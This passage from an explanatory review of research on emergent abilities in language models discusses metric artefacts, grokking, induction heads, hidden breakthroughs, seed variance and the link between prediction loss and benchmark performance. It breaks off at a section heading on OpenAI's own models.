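Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 but scores better on edit distance than 9699, which is off by only 25, because 2724 has one wrong digit and 9699 has three. Scoring by numerical error reverses the ranking. Counting wrong digits is a sensible way to detect partial learning in a model that writes digit by digit, but it is only one of several possible partial-credit scores, which need not all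 rise smoothly.

### How much of the rise the formula explains

The formula can also be used to check how much of GPT-3's rise comes from the metric. Combining the two equations gives

exact match = e^(−L(N/c)^α).

A larger L has the same effect here as a larger c, so longer answers move the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. This explains why scores can stay near zero across several model sizes. How fast they rise afterwards depends on α, which describes how quickly the model's loss on the task falls.

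For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever the length of the answer. That takes a model about 22 times larger if the loss is inversely proportional to model size (α = −1), or about 480 times larger if it is inversely proportional to the square root of model size (α = −1/2).

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% when the model became 13.5 times larger. Under the formula, its loss per token must have fallen by a factor of 11, so α was about −0.93. The loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. The metric can explain the long flat stretch, but it can explain the rise only if arithmetic improved unusually fast.

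If an answer consists of three independent digits, the exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% reported by Ganguli and colleagues correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Models below 6 billion parameters got less than 22% of digits right. The converted curve rises earlier and more evenly, so exact match exaggerated how suddenly GPT-3 learned to add. But a large part of the improvement did occur between the two largest models, where the share of correct digits rose by 50 percentage points.

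### Which metrics show jumps on BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query other model families, so for their second test they analysed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if a model family had suddenly acquired an ability, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should cluster under a few metrics.

They searched for jumps with an emergence score that BIG-bench's creators devised. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. The score is negative if results get worse as models grow. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. They then used Wei's hand-made list, in which 4 of the 39 metrics showed it. More than 92% of the listed abilities appeared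 under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The emergence score is a questionable way to detect emergence. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. A family that scored 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 11.3% would pass with 103, despite rising only 10.3 points, because its early steps are small. The score therefore depends more on a flat start than on a large rise, and a strict cut-off will miss many steep curves.

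The 92% figure also depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If 90% of all results came from them, about 90% of the jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and jumps seldom appeared under the other metrics, which is better evidence that the metric matters.

Partial-credit metrics can also change sharply, which weakens the earlier evidence of Wei and colleagues. One of their partial-credit metrics was BLEU, which compares runs of one, two, three and four tokens with a reference answer and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If each token is correct independently with probability p, these rates are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, so BLEU is about p^2.5. This is still much less steep than p^10 and could explain only part of a steep rise. But BLEU drops to zero if no run of four tokens matches,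 which easily happens with short answers. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, both changed sharply with small changes in token accuracy.

The researchers then looked at multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible answers, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one. Berti and colleagues count three tasks where the switch removed signs of emergence, and note that a task on Swahili proverbs had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

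The 2022 paper helps identify a weakness in this result. The Brier score, where lower is better, can improve steadily as a family of models becomes less overconfident, even if the models get no better at choosing answers. For example, a model that picks one of two options at random with 99% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.49, while a model that gives each option 50% has a score of 0.25. To show that a jump in accuracy had hidden earlier progress, researchers would also need to show that the probability of the correct option was already rising relative to the others.

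The formula p^L does not apply to multiple choice, since the model makes only one choice per question. The steep rise must therefore come from the cut-off, which produces one only if many questions cross it at about the same model size. Similarly, a class's pass rate rises more abruptly when the students have similar scores. The cut-off explains how a small change in probability can produce a right answer, but not why so many questions cross it together.

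Chance could account for some of the reported jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 possible combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million, which seems to be a slip. Not every task uses every metric, but even a few thousand noisy curves will include some that happen to stay flat and then rise. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that researchers who claimed emergence may not have allowed for this.

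### Producing jumps in vision networks

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure. They knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in vision models, so they tried to produce such abilities by changing only the metric.

Researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

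The choice of metric also made an ability seem to emerge in transformers, the type of network behind language models, when they classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size, but the ability seemed to emerge when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. A family of older image networks showed the same pattern on handwritten digits.

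These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump in quite different kinds of network when a family of models improves smoothly, but they cannot show that this happened in GPT-3, LaMDA or PaLM. The researchers chose the cut-offs and sequence lengths to produce jumps, while designers of language benchmarks usually chose exact match to test for correct answers.

### Wei's reply

Wei answered the criticisms in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but argues that exact match is often what people care about. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use.

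This argument is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it does not show that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues could accept it without giving up their explanation. They say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies measuring whether people's judgements have a threshold.

Wei also points out that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In one BIG-bench task, the model converts text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, and even the loss has a large kink as models grow. On other tasks, scores fall across several model sizes before they rise sharply. p^L cannot explain this pattern, because it always rises when p rises. If exact match really falls, either the model's token accuracy has fallen or its errors have become less clustered, so something other than the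 metric must have changed.

Wei also replies to two objections about the horizontal axis. Some critics blamed the logarithmic scale, so he redrew the arithmetic results on a linear one, and GPT-3's rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Others argued that the curve would be smooth if researchers trained models of enough intermediate sizes. Wei grants this but says the scores would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat part.

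### Smooth in hindsight and predictable in advance

The rescored curves do not settle Wei's last point, which is about prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues called the improvement "predictable" as well as smooth, but they predicted how the scores of existing models would change under a different metric or a longer answer. They did not forecast a larger model's score from the scores of smaller ones.

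To make such a forecast, a researcher would have to choose a smooth measure before seeing the jump, extrapolate it to the larger model and convert the result into the score of interest. Each of these steps can go wrong. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that loss on six tasks improved even among the small models, but they found no way to use it to predict where accuracy would rise. In his reply, Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact match or multiple choice. He called it an open question and said a smooth measure that could predict the jump would be very significant.

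Converting token accuracy to exact match also magnifies errors. If a researcher correctly predicts that token accuracy will be between 93% and 97%, exact match on a 10-token answer could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. On a 50-token answer it could be anywhere from 3% to 22%, so the upper estimate is about eight times the lower one.

Poor resolution also makes it hard to tell whether small models have begun to learn. If a researcher knows only that they scored below 1% on three-digit sums, their accuracy per digit could be 10%, which is guessing, or 21%, which would show some learning. Better tests would help to tell these cases apart. In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and much larger test sets for anyone who needs to use exact match.

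### What Schaeffer and colleagues claimed

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" became more cautious between versions. The preprint of May 2023 said that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published at NeurIPS later that year called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. The published version argues that some previously claimed abilities "appear to be mirages".

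An article about the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further than the paper itself, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The paper contains no forecast of general intelligence, and its evidence comes from arithmetic, existing benchmark results and small vision networks.

The published version also allows for other causes. One proposal is that the power law describing a model's improvement can change slope at some scale. Another is that models learn many small, separate skills, and a larger model is more likely to have all the skills a task requires. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others are effects of the metric.

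Later studies described by Berti and colleagues give some support to each side. In 2025, Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. They found sharp transitions in how much the models learned about the invented people, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The transitions also appeared in the prediction loss on held-out text, so an all-or-nothing score could not have created them.

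Sun and Wang, also in 2025, analysed two sets of public results covering 1,186 and 4,569 models on twelve benchmarks, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. The curves were continuous, although some rose and fell. They had far more data than the 2022 paper, but they pooled models with different architectures and training. If each family jumped at a different size, as LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM did on some tasks, a curve fitted to all the families would be smooth, just as the average of the ten sudden learners was.

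## Small neural networks watched during training: gradual inside, sudden outside, and the reverse

Large language models cost too much to train hundreds of times. A small network trains in a few hours, so researchers can save copies during training (checkpoints), examine each one, and repeat the run from other random starting points. In most of these experiments, the control variable is training time, and the model stays the same size.

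### Grokking on a clock with 113 hours

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks' accuracy on unseen problems often rose sharply long after they were getting every training problem right. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights.

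Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to almost 100%.

The delay depends on how much data the network gets. It appeared when the network trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network handled unseen pairs almost at once, and with 10% or 20% it still couldn't handle them after 40,000 epochs.

### How the network adds

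The trained network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where a and b are the two numbers to add.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos w(a + b − c) in the same way.
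4. Add up these cosines over several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate that answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, just short of a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Its two scores add up to 0.008, while the correct answer's add up to 2. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

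Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. These interventions are the stronger evidence, because a network could contain a periodic pattern without using it.

### Restricted and excluded loss

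Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the rotation method had developed at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, a term they took from Boaz Barak and colleagues for quantities that improve smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour. Both start with a Fourier transform, which splits the network's outputs over all 12,769 pairs into waves of different frequencies.

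- Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and deletes the rest. It measures how well the network would do with the rotation method alone.
- Excluded loss deletes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. The researchers calculate it on the training pairs, where it measures how well the network would do from memory.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

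| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A made-up example shows how the training loss can stay flat in the middle phase. Suppose that on a training problem the network scores the correct answer 10 points above its rivals, entirely from memory. Later, memory and rotation contribute 5 points each, and later still all 10 come from rotation. The training loss stays the same because the total lead does, but excluded loss rises steadily because it counts only the part from memory. On an unseen problem, memory only adds noise, which can favour a wrong answer. If the noise is worth 6 points and rotation 5, the network gets the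 problem wrong until rotation grows enough to outweigh the noise.

All the unseen problems depend on the same rotation method, so many of them cross this line at about the same time. But the cut-off in accuracy cannot fully explain the leap, because test loss has no cut-off and also drops suddenly. Some internal quantities also change faster at the same time. During cleanup, the total size of the weights falls sharply, and the weights become concentrated in a few frequencies much faster than before. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift". This is true of the rotation method, which develops over 8,000 epochs before the leap, but the network removes the memorised solution much faster.

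The choice of axis also affects how sudden the leap looks. On a linear axis covering the first 14,000 epochs, cleanup takes up a third of the width. On a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1, it takes up about 4%, and the leap looks nearly vertical.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment from four other random starting points, and each network learned the same method and went through the same three phases. All five networks had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

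*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reviews the research since then, some of which supports the Fourier account. For a simplified type of network, mathematicians have proved that each neuron uses a single frequency in the solution with the widest margin between right and wrong answers. However, that solution as a whole uses every frequency, while the trained transformer used five, and the proof does not cover when the structure forms. Other researchers who reverse-engineered networks found several different algorithms for arithmetic, so a measure designed around rotation could miss progress in a network that adds in another way.

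Researchers still disagree about the cause of the delay. One proposal is that the weights start too large and take a long time to shrink. Another is that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient one, and a third is that the network's internal features hardly change at first and adapt to the task only later. Some researchers also report late generalisation in models whose features never change, which the gradual growth of a new circuit cannot explain. The role of weight decay is also disputed. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). An earlier group had reported grokking with no explicit regularisation, and Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in that group's training had a similar effect.

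Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's own experiments confirm, for a different network and training method, that a network can change a lot while its training loss barely moves. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Before starting the 20 runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% over this window and the network still got every training pair right, while test accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. The share of the hidden layer's activity that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

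To test what the hidden layer could already support, they also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs at each checkpoint and scored it on the unseen ones, without putting it into the network. The new layer reached 90% on the unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden layer's features were therefore good enough for that score well before the network's own output layer made proper use of them.

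The training method in these experiments takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which makes the weights more likely to keep changing while the loss stays flat. The experiments show that a network can learn during a plateau in the loss, but they cannot show how often this happens under ordinary training.

### Induction heads: a sharp drop in the loss itself

Some abrupt changes are visible in the loss without any special measure. One example is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the sequence 8 3 1 9 came earlier and the model now sees 8 3 1, the head predicts 9.

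The mechanism needs two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. The first head records at each position which token came just before. The second uses these records to locate an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and predicts that the token at that position will come next.

Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of random tokens, each with one repeated stretch, and the loss dropped sharply as induction heads formed. The network saw new sequences at every step, so it had nothing to memorise, and the training and test losses fell together. When the researchers limited it to 512 sequences, the test loss dropped much later than the training loss, as in grokking. Limited data therefore causes the delay but not the sharp drop, which also occurs when data is unlimited.

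The sharp drop probably happens because the two heads depend on each other. In random text, the previous token does not help predict the next one, so the first head is useless until the second exists, and vice versa. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training begins with rough versions of both. Each improvement in one makes the other more useful, so both improve faster and faster.

A simple model of this process shows that smooth training can produce a steep fall in a continuous score. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, let the benefit be a × b, and suppose each head grows at a rate equal to the other's strength. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially until they reach 1. The benefit is only 1% of its final value halfway through and 10% three quarters of the way through, so nine tenths of the improvement comes in the last quarter. The model leaves out a lot, and Nanda and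 colleagues present their explanation as speculation.

### Abrupt learning under a smooth average

Loss is usually an average over many predictions, which can hide a sharp drop in the loss on some of them. Nanda and colleagues saw this in a network learning to add five-digit numbers. Its answers have six tokens, and the loss on each token had its own sharp drop. One drop, around training step 270, is invisible in the average because it overlaps with the end of an earlier one.

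Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops without deciding in advance which skills to track. Plotting the loss on each example separately is a start, but one example may need several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore split each example's loss again, according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving. Their method is called POLCA, and it works as follows:

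1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in the space of all weights along which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For each example and each direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a separate loss curve for each example and direction.
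4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have a similar shape.

For instance, if an example's loss falls by 0.5 per unit of movement along a direction and the weights move 0.02 units, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.01. Kangaslahti and colleagues drop directions along which the average loss rises over training as a whole. For each remaining direction, they drop the examples whose loss rises along it, which on average removes nearly half of the examples.

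They first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, since the model learned some positions, such as the thousands digit, at a different time from the others, but it did not pick out the digits that need a carry from the column to their right. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry. This is no better than chance, because with random numbers a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5% of the time. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, and that group contained 74% of all the carries that the method had grouped.

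Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if it comes after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, whether or not the bend is abrupt. When the researchers replaced POLCA's directions with random ones, the share fell to 3.1%, so the late bends are at least specific to the directions POLCA selects.

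The 97% figure probably somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it is the best result from dozens of directions, and the researchers chose the type of direction and the grouping settings by how well they worked on this same task. Random directions also produced a group with 90% carries, though it contained fewer carries in total.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one group that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on one kind of noun phrase fell while the loss on a similar-looking kind rose, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the average.

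Many of these examples have smooth loss curves even though their POLCA curves change sharply, so it is unclear whether the model's behaviour on them ever changed abruptly. Any smooth curve can be split into abrupt parts. For example, the steady sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 is the sum of 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, but we can't infer from this how the sequence arose. A split is informative only if there is independent evidence that its parts are real. For the arithmetic model, the carries provide such evidence, because POLCA found them without being given any information about carrying. The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker, because the researchers refined the grammatical labels by hand.

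### The same network from many starting points

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order of its examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much of a jump between two sizes is due to the seed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures this by training small transformers from hundreds of seeds. In the main experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used seven widths and eight depths, with 200 seeds for each. In a second task, models counted upwards from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size.

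At many sizes, models that differed only in their seed formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that almost never could. At larger sizes, more models landed in the successful cluster. The most common score therefore jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the average over all seeds rose more smoothly.

The average score is

average = P·s + (1 − P)·f,

where P is the share of runs that succeed, s the typical score of a success and f that of a failure. Suppose that successes score 90% and failures score zero, and that P is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. The average rises evenly through 18%, 36%, 54% and 72%, although no model ever gets such a score. The most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between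 any two neighbouring sizes, and a 39% chance of seeing the score drop at some point. The average hides the split between runs just as a group learning curve hides sudden learning in individual animals.

In the addition task, P and the average score of the successful runs both rose gradually with size, except at the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly appeared. Successful runs also appeared suddenly as width increased, at two attention heads per layer. The researchers interpret these points as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Finer sampling cannot show whether the change from two layers to three is really a break, because the number of layers must be a whole number. The 200 failures at the smaller size also do not prove that success is impossible there, because a success rate of up to about 1.5% could have gone unnoticed.

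On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the models became wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Wei had argued that the choice of metric could not explain scores that fall before they rise. Variation between seeds might explain them, though nobody has shown that it does in his examples.

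### The worst token in each answer

Exact match might have created these clusters, so the researchers also scored the models by the largest loss on any token:

error = average over all test problems of (largest token loss in the answer).

They calculate each token's loss with the correct earlier tokens in place, so one mistake cannot cause others. They use the largest loss because mistakes are rare and an average would hide them. If 39 tokens in a 40-token answer have a loss of 0.01 and the other has a loss of 3, the average of 0.085 looks excellent, but the largest loss is 3 and the model will probably get the answer wrong.

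The two clusters still appear with this score, and with a score based on the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token. On the counting task, the failures were more spread out and the clusters were harder to see.

A continuous score cannot create a break, but it can push a single group of results into two clusters near the extremes if it changes steeply in the middle of its range and hardly at all near the ends. The largest token loss does not level off for bad answers, because it has no upper limit. The clusters appear under several scores of different shapes, which is better evidence that they are real than the continuity of any one score.

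### Language models and grammar

Training a large language model from hundreds of seeds is too expensive, so the researchers approximated it. They took two small public models, the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

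When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or better. A score near zero is worse than guessing and means the model did not answer in the required format, so the clusters partly reflect whether a model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

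The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss on the answers showed separate clusters among the weakest models, which were not visible in accuracy because these models all scored about zero. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump.

With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model always scored around 25% or better. It trained for five epochs while the smaller one trained for two, so its size may not be the only reason for this result. Replacing the last layers is a limited substitute for training from scratch, because all the copies share most of their original weights.

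A third experiment shows that averaging over seeds does not always produce a smooth curve. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule, which was to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different results. When 10% of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some models still followed the correct rule and others the simpler one. The average jumped because P itself changed steeply.

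### Choosing a progress measure in advance

Restricted and excluded loss explain the jump in test accuracy well, but Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict it in that network, because they had to read the five key frequencies from the finished network. The frequencies also vary between runs. A network trained with another seed used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which were in the first set.

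The problem is smaller for a second network trained on the same task. Addition modulo 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that is calculated for each frequency and takes the largest result. It gave similar curves, and a researcher could calculate it during training without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. They would still need to know that networks solve this task with frequencies, and nobody could have been sure of that before someone had analysed the inside of a trained network.

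Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refit requires less knowledge because its rule does not depend on the finished network or on any theory of how the network adds. In their main experiment, it gave more than 3,000 updates of warning. But it needs test problems with known answers, so it could not reveal an ability nobody had thought to test. It also needs a good stopping rule. A refit that reaches 90% shows that the features are ready, but not how long the network will take to use them.

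Predicting when the leap will come is a problem for all these measures. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to do it, and their five networks leapt at different times. An observer could have inferred from a falling restricted loss that the rotation method was improving, but not that test accuracy would rise around epoch 10,000.

POLCA is retrospective because it selects directions by comparing the start of training with the end. Kangaslahti and colleagues add that larger models would need a way to find directions that takes less compute, and that such frequent checkpoints might not be feasible for them.

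The share of seeds that succeed is an easy measure to choose in advance, and it can give an early warning. In the addition task, a few small models succeeded at sizes where most still failed. But if 5% of runs succeed, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 59 runs. That is practical for a network that trains in six hours, but not for a large language model, which developers might train only once.

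## Capabilities plotted against prediction loss: from 2024 checkpoints to OpenAI's 2026 disclosure

A developer who can afford to train a large model only once can still test it many times during training, as its prediction loss falls. Some researchers therefore use the loss as the control variable and measure what a model can do at a given loss, whatever its size.

### Replacing size with loss

Parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Meta had trained its model on more text and filtered that text better. Training compute is also a poor guide, because the same amount can train a large model briefly or a small one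 for longer, and the two can end with different losses.

If the amount of training data stays fixed, moving from size to loss only relabels the axis. Du and colleagues use a standard formula,

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are positive constants, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Each size then has exactly one loss. If an ability appears once the loss drops below some value η, it also appears once the model has more than

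N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. This is how Du and colleagues account for the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022.

When the amount of data varies too, sizes and losses no longer match one to one. A small model trained for long enough may reach a loss below η, while a large one stopped early may not. Such models scatter on a graph of ability against size, but if ability depends on loss, they should fall on a single curve when ability is plotted against loss.

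### A bend at the same loss in three models

Du and colleagues tested this with three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 200 in all, and ran each on twelve benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same type of architecture, the same body of training text and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

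For each benchmark, the points from the three large models fell on one curve. On eight benchmarks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. The 28 smaller models followed the same curves on the eight easier benchmarks and stayed near chance on the four harder ones.

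At losses below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so the curves change slope but do not jump. Du and colleagues still call these abilities emergent, redefining the term to mean absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. They stress that extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the climb.

They also checked whether right-or-wrong scoring had produced the bend, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023 for other abilities. For MMLU and C-Eval, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. This is good evidence that the bend is real, because changes in confidence alone cannot move this measure. A model that guesses among four options gives the correct one an average probability of 25%, however confident its guesses are.

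The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, also improved once loss fell below the threshold. It had been falling before then, but no lower than 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing and gives every option 25%. Until the threshold, the models were only becoming less overconfident. Overconfidence had also complicated the earlier results for LaMDA.

The four benchmarks that share a threshold provide narrower evidence than four unrelated tests would. One maths set is a translation of the other, and the two exam tests are alike, so their shared threshold is less surprising. Du and colleagues also scored the maths problems only by exact match, so the metric could still be causing the bend there. They think the four benchmarks are simply harder than the rest. RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start, so the format alone probably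 wasn't what delayed improvement on the exam tests.

As a further check, they read losses and scores off the published graphs for four sizes of LLaMA. Most of these points also fell on one curve for each task. But the six tasks covered general questions and common sense, not exams or maths, so this check could not confirm the threshold. Loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the value of 2.2 means little outside this experiment and cannot be compared with the OpenAI figures below.

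### Why loss predicts particular skills poorly

Pretraining loss averages over every kind of text, while a benchmark score depends on a few particular tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on them falls by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. The model could go from answering almost no questions correctly on a benchmark for that skill to answering most of them correctly, while its average loss hardly changed.

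In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues described another obstacle in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. The table gives a made-up example with four options, with the remaining probability going to other text.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Correct option's share of the four | Result |
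|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% | right |
| Larger | 30% | 35% | 10% | 40% | wrong |

The loss on the correct answer improves from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. This can happen if the larger model has also learned that a popular misconception is a likely continuation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training compute is most strongly related to the log-probability of the correct answer, less strongly to that answer's share of the probability among the options, and least strongly to accuracy. To forecast accuracy, researchers would also have to forecast the probability of specific wrong answers, which the group thought might be possible.

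This is consistent with the smooth curves Du and colleagues found. They averaged over whole benchmarks, which partly cancels out fluctuations on single questions, and their models were all trained on the same text.

A model's loss can also get worse as its accuracy improves if it becomes more confident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model will have worse perplexity, even if it is right more often, unless its gain in accuracy is large enough. Suppose one model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and always assigns its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50. Another answers 85% correctly but always assigns its choice 99%, and its average loss is 0.70 because its loss on each wrong answer is so high.

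Changes in training further weaken the link between loss and performance. Du and colleagues cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after further training on a task, and Shin and colleagues, who found that low perplexity does not always bring good few-shot performance when the training text changes. Companies usually change both the training text and the later training from one commercial model to the next.

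### OpenAI's account of its own models

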